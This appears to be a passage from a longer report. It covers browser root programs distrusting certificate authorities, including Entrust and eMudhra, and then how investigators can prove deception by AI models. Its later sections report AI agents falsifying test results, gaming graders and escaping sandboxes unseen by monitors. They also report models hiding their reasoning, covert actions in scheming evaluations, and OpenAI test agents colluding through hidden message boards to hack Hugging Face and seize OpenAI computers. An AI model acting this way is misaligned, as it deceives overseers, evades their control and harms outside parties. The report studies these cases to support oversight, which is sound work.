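Hardeman also raised a practical objection, that a government wanting to intercept traffic could quietly buy a struggling CA, whereas DarkMatter had applied under its own name. A developer writing in the Tor Project's *Distrust DarkMatter Intermediate CAs* thought that blocking one intermediate was probably pointless except as a political statement, since a company could get another under a different name. Sleevi wanted to close this gap by making CAs disclose their owners and by vetting new holders of intermediates as strictly as new roots. Wilson agreed that Mozilla needed to watch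 intermediates more closely, but it had more than 3,000 of them to cover.

The objections do not show that Mozilla should have accepted DarkMatter's roots, since users had plenty of other CAs and the reports described serious abuses. The objections are stronger against blocking the intermediates, which took away something DarkMatter and its customers already had. For that decision, Mozilla could reasonably have asked an outsider to examine the reports, particularly as the appeal took seven months and included no such examination.

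## How root programs acted against Entrust in 2024 and eMudhra in 2026

Entrust and eMudhra lost trust because of how they ran their certificate businesses, whereas Mozilla acted against DarkMatter and TrustCor because of their connections. Entrust, a long-established North American security company, had repeatedly failed to revoke faulty certificates on time. In 2024, Google gave it more than four months' notice before Chrome would reject its new certificates. eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had eight private keys that anyone could guess. A researcher reported the keys in October 2026, and Chrome and Firefox blocked them the same day.

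### Entrust's late revocations

The Baseline Requirements give a CA five days to revoke most misissued certificates, and 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key. The deadlines apply even when the fault is harmless. In March 2024 Entrust learned that more than 26,000 of its Extended Validation certificates broke the guidelines for such certificates by omitting a link to its published rules. The omission put nobody at risk. Entrust kept issuing certificates without the link for a time, and decided not to revoke the existing ones. It argued that two rulebooks conflicted and that mass revocation would disrupt customers for no benefit.

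Entrust had a reasonable point about the rule, which the CA/Browser Forum soon dropped. But Entrust was asking browser makers to let a CA choose which rules to follow. Entrust's customers would be just as unwilling to replace their certificates after a serious fault, so a minor fault is a fair test of whether the CA will insist on replacement.

After participants in Mozilla's public tracker objected, Entrust agreed to revoke the certificates, but it gave many customers far longer than five days. More incidents followed that spring, some involving late revocation and late reporting.

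The deadlines are hard to meet even for a CA that tries. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had left out a required underscore when checking who controlled certain domains. The mistake affected about 83,000 certificates, which had to be revoked within 24 hours. One customer got a court order against the revocation, and DigiCert allowed some critical services a few extra days, but it still finished within a week.

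### The promises of 2020

On 7 May 2024 Ben Wilson, who worked on Mozilla's root program, posted on Mozilla's forum a summary of Entrust's recent incidents, with a public page listing each one. He considered the original faults relatively minor but thought Entrust had made them much worse by deliberately continuing to misissue certificates, reporting poorly and correcting the problems too slowly.

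Wilson also pointed to a 2020 incident in which Entrust signed certificates with the wrong combination of algorithms and then revoked them late. To settle that incident, Entrust promised to stop choosing not to revoke certificates and to plan for the 24-hour and five-day deadlines for doing so. Mozilla gave Entrust until 7 June 2024 to explain what had gone wrong since.

Those promises made the case against Entrust much stronger. A single late revocation might be due to a difficult customer or a misread rule. When a CA repeats the failure four years after promising in writing to prevent it, a root program has good reason to doubt its next promise, whether the CA was insincere or unable to change. An AI developer makes a similar promise when it reports that retraining has removed a fault from a model. Customers can hold the developer to that promise only if it names a test that the retrained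 model could fail.

Entrust delivered its report on time and revised it two weeks later, after readers complained that it was vague. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It described six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments, with no measurable progress. Google did not accuse Entrust of lying or claim that anyone had misused its certificates. Mozilla announced its own cutoff on 31 July.

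Entrust's customers included banks, large companies and government bodies, but it issued a far smaller share of the web's certificates than Symantec had. Google could therefore set a date for withdrawing trust without first arranging for another CA to take over issuance. Entrust itself arranged for another CA, SSL.com, to issue certificates for its customers. In January 2025 Sectigo announced that it had bought Entrust's public certificate business.

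### Why a false date no longer helps

Google's cutoff applied to nine Entrust roots. Chrome would reject a certificate issued under them if its earliest signed certificate timestamp (SCT) was dated after 11 November 2024. Google had first chosen 31 October but moved the date to match a Chrome release.

In 2016 Firefox had judged WoSign's certificates by the start date that WoSign itself wrote. To see why an SCT is harder to evade, suppose a CA wants to sell a certificate in December and have Chrome treat it as one from October:

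- It can write an October start date, but Chrome ignores that date when applying the cutoff.
- It can leave out the SCTs, but Chrome rejects certificates without them.
- It can copy an SCT from an October certificate, but the log's signature covers the contents of that certificate, including the web address and public key, so it will not match the new one.
- It can ask a log for a false timestamp, but then it needs a dishonest log operator. The log must also either leave the certificate out, which an audit could expose, or add it weeks late where anyone can see it.

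The cutoff does not stop a CA from issuing many certificates just before the date. Google suggested that Entrust's customers get new certificates before the cutoff to gain time. Certificates could last up to 398 days at the time, so Chrome might still accept some from Entrust in December 2025. That risk was tolerable for a CA whose main fault was slow revocation, especially since the certificates were in public logs.

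Firefox did not yet check SCTs in 2024, so Mozilla's cutoff of 30 November still relied on the dates Entrust put in its certificates. This was less of a problem than it had been with WoSign, because nobody had accused Entrust of falsifying dates.

Cutoffs have also become quicker as the maximum certificate lifetime has fallen. Waiting for all the old certificates to expire would have taken 39 months for WoSign, but only 13 for Entrust. Since March 2026, new certificates can last at most 200 days.

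### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Google used the same method on 30 May 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. Chrome would reject any certificate from either CA if the certificate's earliest SCT was dated after 31 July. Google again cited compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress, this time pointing to a pattern of behaviour over the previous year. It did not report an attack or a forged certificate in either case.

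The repeated wording suggests that Google was applying a settled standard, which makes its decisions easier to anticipate. But the standard does not specify how many failures are too many or how long a CA has to improve. Google gave these two CAs about two months' notice, less than half of what it gave Entrust, and the standard does not explain the difference.

### Eight keys that anyone could guess

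The eMudhra case began with a fault that left no room for interpretation. The keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a private key is a whole number *k* and the public key is a point on a curve:

*Q* = *k* × *G*

Here *G* is a fixed, public starting point. Anyone who has *k* can easily calculate *Q*, but calculating *k* from *Q* is infeasible if *k* is a random 384-bit number, because there are too many possibilities. But eMudhra's eight private keys were all below 256, so an attacker could multiply *G* by each number from 1 to 255 and see which result matched the public key in the certificate. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that one key was 4 and others were 56 and 115.

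The keys belonged to intermediate certificates, six for websites and two for signing software. An attacker with any of the six website keys could forge a certificate for any web address.

The researcher, who goes by Wayne, proved he had the private keys without revealing them. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) explains that he used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Anyone could check the signatures against eMudhra's public keys, and only someone with the private keys could have made them. Browser makers could therefore confirm the compromise without eMudhra's logs, its cooperation or a theory about its motives.

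| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | eMudhra generated the keys |
| 17 October 2026 | Wayne reported them, and Chrome and Firefox blocked them |
| 18 October | eMudhra revoked the eight intermediates |
| 19 October | Apple blocked them |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocked them, and Mozilla removed the root that had signed them from its shared root list |
| 22 October | eMudhra announced that it would leave the business |
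| 27 October | Google's planned date for removing the same root from Chrome |
| 7 November | eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates |
| 16 November | Google's cutoff for eMudhra's other root in Chrome |

### From the report to the block

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) states that the report arrived at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October. Mozilla received it at 20:06 and finished blocking the certificates at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Both browsers download their block lists automatically, so users didn't have to install an update or restart anything.

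Chrome blocked the public keys themselves, not just particular certificates. Sectigo had cross-signed the six website intermediates, so each had two certificates, one leading to eMudhra's G3 root and one leading to an old root now run by Sectigo. Blocking G3 alone would have left the second path open.

Many programs other than browsers copy Mozilla's root list but not its block list, so Mozilla removed the G3 root from the shared list on 20 October, even though Firefox users were already safe. Jackson warned that some legitimate websites would stop working in those programs until the sites changed certificates. Kumar (2026), in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, reports that Google removed the root for a similar reason, because some apps and devices did not receive or enforce the blocks.

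Some programs still accepted certificates through the Sectigo path after G3 was removed. Jackson's page gave expert Linux users instructions for removing both roots by hand, and included a warning that ordinary users should not try. On Macs, Safari blocked the certificates within days, but the built-in command-line tools relied on a separate file, which Apple corrected on 9 November, more than three weeks after the report. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where such root lists are stored. The faulty intermediates were not due to expire until 2040, so an overlooked device could accept forgeries for years.

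Nobody has found an attack that used the keys. Kumar reports that Google found no website certificates from the six intermediates in public logs before its block. This is good evidence that the keys weren't used against recent versions of Chrome and desktop Firefox, which reject unlogged certificates, but weak evidence for software that doesn't require SCTs. An attacker could have used an unlogged forgery against such software at any time in the previous 18 months.

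### Universities and Indian government websites

eMudhra said that none of the eight intermediates had ever issued a certificate to a customer. Blocking them therefore cost website owners almost nothing. Removing the G3 root did affect customers because it had also signed other, sound intermediates.

EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026) relays eMudhra's statement that the removal affected one group of customers in the United States. eMudhra moved this group, which held about 30,800 certificates, to its other main root, G1. According to anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), the customer was probably InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities. On 10 November InCommon announced that its G1 intermediate was "no longer viable for public trust" and told universities to get replacements from SSL.com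 by the end of 16 November. If anoni.net is right about the customer, the universities had to change certificates twice in about a month.

Some Indian government websites also appear to have failed. Two user reports linked to the main incident in Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), a ticket in its public tracker, name these sites:

- tec.gov.in, the site of the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre.
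- udyamregistration.gov.in, where small businesses register with the government.

Both reports described a page that would not load because the connection was not secure, and Mozilla closed them as duplicates of the eMudhra incident. The reports suggest the disruption affected more than eMudhra's American customers, but they do not establish how long the sites were unavailable or how many other sites failed to load.

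On 21 October, India's IT ministry set up a special team to investigate. It described the effects on Indian websites as very limited and brief, and complained that some social media accounts were "indulging in fear mongering". Google had not yet removed the G3 root from Chrome when the ministry gave this reassurance. On the same day CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers could impersonate websites and make malicious software look genuine. It told organisations to update their software and never to bypass certificate warnings. CERT-In also said that India's regulated digital signature services, a separate part of eMudhra's business, were unaffected. IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) reports that officials said they were also checking with other operators.

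### What eMudhra could not explain

eMudhra apologised and said that it had revoked the intermediates within 14 hours. Its first account blamed a step in the key generation ceremony, the supervised procedure in which a CA creates its keys, but did not identify the exact cause. It later said that a script had produced a weak set of keys alongside the strong ones, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). The two sets had similar labels, and staff used the wrong one. Two independent audits failed to detect this, although a simple test of the public keys would have been enough.

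On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, said the business brought in only 1% of revenue and had become costly to run. He blamed "social media amplification" for the pressure on the company. Hindustan Times' *eMudhra shuts global website certificate business after key flaws exposed* (2026) reports that eMudhra called the scrutiny "disproportionate".

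The G1 root was still trusted at that stage. Mozilla said it had no immediate plan to remove the root, and eMudhra had said its other intermediates were unaffected. But root programs and members of the public kept asking how eMudhra had handled its keys.

In early November eMudhra confirmed a second problem. According to anoni.net's summary of eMudhra's 10 November report, the April 2025 ceremony had produced eight strong RSA intermediate keys as well as the eight weak ones, which were of a different type. CAs are supposed to keep private keys inside a hardware security module, a device built to stop keys from leaking. eMudhra had let all 16 pass through the memory of an ordinary computer program while importing them. It had no evidence that anyone had copied the keys, but it could not show that it had followed its own rules. Four of the eight RSA intermediates had been issuing certificates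 to customers since May.

eMudhra revoked these intermediates on 7 November, giving "cessation of operation" as the reason instead of a compromised key. Someone asked about this in Mozilla's tracker on the day of the report, and eMudhra had not answered by 14 November. Its choice is defensible if the keys were safe, but the company had just conceded that it could not prove they were.

Google then announced that Chrome would reject certificates under G1 whose earliest signed certificate timestamp was dated after 16 November. Older certificates would keep working, and companies could override the cutoff on their own machines. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says that eMudhra had not answered the questions about key handling as Google expected, or shown convincingly that the risk was limited to the known weak keys.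 Google warned that it might act sooner or more harshly if it learned of further risks.

Mozilla put the same cutoff date into Firefox's code. Microsoft was stricter and scheduled an update for 16 November that would remove default trust in four eMudhra roots, including G1, from its Edge browser. If a university had not yet replaced a G1 certificate, its site could therefore work in Chrome but not in Edge.

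### A pattern, a proof and an unanswered question

Most of Entrust's individual faults were small, and the case against it depended on how often they recurred after it had promised to improve. Browser makers needed years to collect that evidence, but the facts were little disputed because many came from Entrust's own incident reports. This gives CAs an incentive to report fewer faults, since a CA that reports every fault also documents the case for its removal. Google can fairly reply that it acted because Entrust had not improved.

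Eight signatures were enough to justify an emergency block of eMudhra's G3 root. Browser makers knew exactly what to block and could do it before the news became public, unlike in DigiNotar's case.

Nobody had found a weak key under the G1 root, so Google based its decision on a known failure elsewhere in eMudhra and on the company's inability to rule out others. eMudhra's complaint about disproportionate scrutiny is only slightly persuasive here, because only the company knew how it had created its keys, and its early assurance about the other intermediates had left out a serious problem. A cutoff was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, because it stopped new certificates without breaking every existing one. None of this proves that eMudhra deceived anyone. It may not have understood its own key ceremony, but that would also be a good reason not to rely on it.

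### Penalties short of removal

Critics argue that root programs have too few penalties between public criticism and the loss of a CA's business. A cutoff does little harm to websites, but it hurts the CA nearly as much as immediate removal. A root program may tolerate repeated failures because the only effective punishment seems excessive. Entrust's case fits this criticism, because the company missed revocation deadlines in 2020, made promises, and faced no serious penalty until 2024.

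Root programs have tried milder measures, such as the logging rule Google imposed on Symantec in 2015. A program can also shorten the lifetime of a CA's certificates, require extra audits, refuse new roots or restrict the CA to certain domains. Fines would be harder to impose, because browser makers are not regulators and generally don't charge CAs for inclusion.

These measures have drawbacks. Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more work for customers who did nothing wrong, and extra audits help only if the auditors look for the right fault. Special restrictions may fail in software that copies a root list, as Debian's users found with Symantec. A CA might also decide that a mild penalty is worth accepting.

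Limiting the lifetime of Entrust's certificates after 2020 would still have been worth trying. A certificate that expires in 90 days does less damage if the CA fails to revoke it, and customers who replace certificates often are better prepared to do it in a hurry. The penalty would also have given Entrust a reason to improve while it still had a business to protect. It would not have helped with eMudhra's weak keys, because an attacker who holds an intermediate's key can keep making new certificates until browsers reject the intermediate.

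## What can prove that an AI model deceived

The eight signatures that exposed eMudhra's weak keys were proof that anyone could check. Deception by an AI model is harder to prove, because investigators have to establish what the model did, what information it had, and whether it acted to mislead someone. They can draw on logs of its actions, the reasoning it writes down, its answers to questions, repeated tests, and measurements of its internal activity.

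### Logs of what the model did

An agent's log lists the commands it ran, the files it changed and the results it received. Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed, but its log shows that it ran them, received eleven failures and edited the results file. Without any theory of how the model thinks, investigators can establish that the report was false and that the agent had the information to give a true one.

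Comparing a model's report with the work itself can also reveal smaller falsehoods. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes quick, tentative tests of Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, which at first looked like a grader error because Fable's descriptions of its work seemed honest. But the numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the code did.

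Logs are much weaker evidence of a model's motive than of its actions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. The monitor missed this, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had just picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants than that it planned to hide anything.

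To distinguish a habit from a plan, investigators can change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden, and whose owner thinks it needs the toilet. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a routine and isn't trying to influence the owner's beliefs. Similarly, an investigator could give the coding agent a task in which the reviewer receives the test results directly. If the agent knows this and still edits its own copy, it gains nothing, so habit becomes the better explanation.

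Logs are also less useful for stopping deception as it happens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

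The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. An investigator reading a complete log after an incident knows what to look for, so the log can be good evidence even when live monitoring has failed.

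### What the model wrote while reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this text is the most direct evidence of motive. If the coding agent wrote that it would change the results file so the reviewer would not notice the failures, there would be little doubt that it meant to deceive. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* found in 2025 that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. A weaker model, GPT-4o, could read and monitor the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini.

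Models often deceive without writing down a plan to do so. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, looked at cases where models misreported their own work. The reasoning before a false summary was often as bland as "Let me summarize what I've done." The study could not tell whether the models intended to deceive or had a habit that happened to produce false reports. It also found that models that cheated more on long tasks made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a nonexistent software tool. This is weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff.

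Training can make the written reasoning less informative. In October 2026 Google reported on a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been affecting the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

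| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the reasoning made it stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

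Models also have less need to write down their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take such a student six minutes.

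AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. It tested models only under explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that it gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

A written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception, at least when the model is doing real work. Written reasoning that contains no such plan is weak evidence of honesty, and it is getting weaker as models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

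### What the model says when questioned

Investigators can also ask the model what it did. Asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers often shows what a model believes. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method is unreliable for detecting deception, because a model that is keeping up a lie may continue to do so under questioning.

A model that consistently gives a false answer may also be sincere. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying.

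Confessions have a similar problem. A model may agree with an accusation because the question seems to call for agreement. If investigators question a fresh copy about an earlier task, it has no memory of that task and can only interpret the record they show it. Its answers are most useful when they point to something investigators can check, such as a file or command they had overlooked.

### What repeated tests found

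Repeated tests measure how often a model behaves deceptively, which a single transcript cannot show. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the best-known tests, which OpenAI ran jointly with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming.

The researchers could not observe scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and another required the model to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply.

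Different researchers built the final tests separately, using different methods, to check that the models had learned more than the training examples. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI also used a separate evaluation of conversations that resembled real use, including cases where ChatGPT said it had finished a task when it had not.

| Test | Before training | After training |
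|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The percentages in the third row were measured with a different method, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Still, deception fell by roughly half in the realistic conversations and by about 97% in the constructed tests. OpenAI did not fully understand the difference but suggested it might be because the models could often tell they were being tested.

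The researchers checked this by editing the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being in a test and rarer when they inserted such passages. The models had also become more aware of tests during the anti-scheming training, as they did during ordinary training, so some of the improvement may have been better behaviour under observation. OpenAI acknowledged that training might eliminate scheming or teach a model to conceal it, and that the two outcomes look the same from the outside.

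The study also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Users cannot see o3's full reasoning, and Apollo could inspect it only because OpenAI granted limited access for the length of the project. An outside investigator with a real complaint against a model might not get that access.

### When the model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has since become much more common. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

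Awareness of being tested does not always make models look better than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its results strongly in opposite directions.

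A model may therefore fail a safety test because it misunderstood what the test required, and its developer could withdraw it even though it behaves acceptably in real work. Keeping a model that behaves unacceptably is the more dangerous error, but a fair procedure has to allow for both.

### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also look inside a model while it works, usually with a probe, a simple program that sorts the numbers a model produces internally into categories such as "honest" and "deceptive". Probes are the first layer of the system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Their main appeal is that they do not rely on what the model writes.

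To build and check a probe, researchers need examples known to be deceptive and examples known to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack good examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. If researchers label examples using a model's written reasoning, they may build a probe that detects talk about deception and misses deception that the model never mentions. This was less of a worry in 2025, because the most sophisticated known cases still relied on written reasoning, but AISI's results since then make it more pressing.

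Deception may also have no single internal pattern to find. A chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without any part of it representing that attack, because it finds each move through a separate search. A model's deception could likewise come from a different mechanism in each situation.

Smith and colleagues conclude that developers need evidence that a detector works before they use its readings to justify a disruptive step, such as pausing a model's deployment. Even without that evidence, a probe's alarm is a good reason to examine the logs, because doing so takes little effort if the alarm turns out to be false.

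### How much one failed test proves

A test that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of models are schemers, and that a test flags 60% of schemers and 2% of honest models. The probability that a flagged model is a schemer is:

(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.006 / 0.0258 ≈ 23%

The test is 30 times as likely to flag a schemer as an honest model, but honest models are 99 times as common. A second, independent test multiplies the odds by 30 again, which raises the probability to about 90%. The same calculation with 10,000 models looks like this:

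| Stage | Schemers | Honest models | Share who are schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged once | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Flagged by two related tests | 48 | 99 | 33% |

The last row assumes that the tests are not independent. Whatever caused the first test to wrongly flag an honest model often affects the second test too, so half of the wrongly flagged honest models fail again, along with 80% of the flagged schemers. Two flags then leave the probability at only 33%. If the second test always repeated the first one's result, the probability would stay at 23%.

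Repeated tests of one model are seldom independent. Every run uses the same model, and often the same scenario and grader, so an ambiguous instruction, a faulty grader or a single cue can affect all of them. For example, when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. More runs of the same test would measure each rate more precisely, but they would not show which rate applies to real work.

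The same problem affects good results. In the example, one pass lowers the probability of scheming from 1% to about 0.4%. Ten passes would lower it much further if the tests were independent, but a schemer that recognises the first test will probably recognise the other nine.

If the test flagged 5% of honest models instead of 2%, a single flag would mean only an 11% chance of scheming. Nobody can measure this false-positive rate well without a group of models known to be honest. The 1% starting estimate of scheming would be far too low for a model already caught editing its test results in real work. Investigators learn more from a second piece of evidence of a different kind, such as a log from real use, than from another round of similar tests.

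### The role-play objection

Sceptics argue that in many apparent cases of deception, the model is playing a part that researchers gave it, and is no more lying than an actor who says false lines on stage. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a widely used set of honesty tests. In one test, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was safe, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story. When asked who would probably write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher would. When told to stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped the character.

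The objection also applies to earlier work at Apollo. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) describes experiments that used prompts to set up situations in which models might scheme. These experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do without those prompts.

Role-play is a less convincing explanation of false reports in ordinary work, because a user who asks ChatGPT to improve some code has not invited it to play a character. OpenAI's realistic conversations included such false reports. Sceptics can still reply that these come from a habit of bluffing, in which case the reports would be unreliable but the model would not be scheming. The changed-situation tests described earlier are the best way to tell bluffing from scheming.

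An AI that acts as if it is in a game can also cause real harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation. A company that relies on an AI overseer can reasonably stop using it after repeated false approvals, whatever the explanation, just as browser makers blocked eMudhra's keys without asking about its motives. But the company should not call the overseer a schemer based on a fictional scenario, particularly if others will then withdraw trust from related models.

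### A record the model cannot alter

WoSign could falsify the dates in its certificates but not the timestamps signed by public logs. An equivalent for AI would have to record what a model did without relying on the model, or on a developer with an interest in the result. It could work like this:

1. The agent can act only through a gateway, a program that passes its commands on to other systems.
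2. The gateway records each command and its result in a log that the agent has no permission to change.
3. The gateway computes a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry would then change every later hash.
4. Every few minutes, the gateway sends the latest hash to an outside organisation, which signs it with the time and keeps a copy.

The first two steps guard against the agent, while the others guard against a developer who might want to alter the log after an incident. The outside organisation would receive only hashes, so customers would not have to show it their data. The log should also identify the exact version of the model.

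Such a record would be most useful after an incident. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Even if live monitoring weakens, investigators could use the record to compare what an agent reported with what it did.

The record would miss anything the agent did by getting around the gateway, and AISI's sandbox results suggest that this is a realistic concern. The outside signature would show that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the gateway recorded it correctly. The systems that produce the most important facts should therefore sign them. For example, if the test server signed its record of the eleven failures, a customer could prove the agent's report false without the developer's help.

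A developer could record the agent's written reasoning in the same log. That would prove what the agent wrote and when, but not that the text reflected the agent's actual reasons.

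## How OpenAI responded to its agents' break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI had logs of the agents' actions and written reasoning, but it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. OpenAI later shut down the model mainly responsible and let outside researchers study part of the record.

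### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and use one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible.

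Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software, and found a way through that server to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated this way. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. They used login credentials found online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to copy private data and code.

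OpenAI (2026) first reported that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their logs and fail them for cheating. The scorer didn't read the logs, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

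On 19 July, agents in later test runs gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. In one run they reused keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. That run used a different internal model, which was from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but had different final training. OpenAI reports that none of these events affected customer data.

### Who noticed, and when

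Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had shut the agents out by 13 July. It still did not know whose model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI was unaware of the attack.

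OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned activity on its network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for OpenAI's network but flattering, since Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems a week before OpenAI made the connection.

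OpenAI had also had earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
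| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the software server, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |

Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. The decision of 27 June looks the worst in hindsight, because staff already knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and they would have lost little by stopping one test. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

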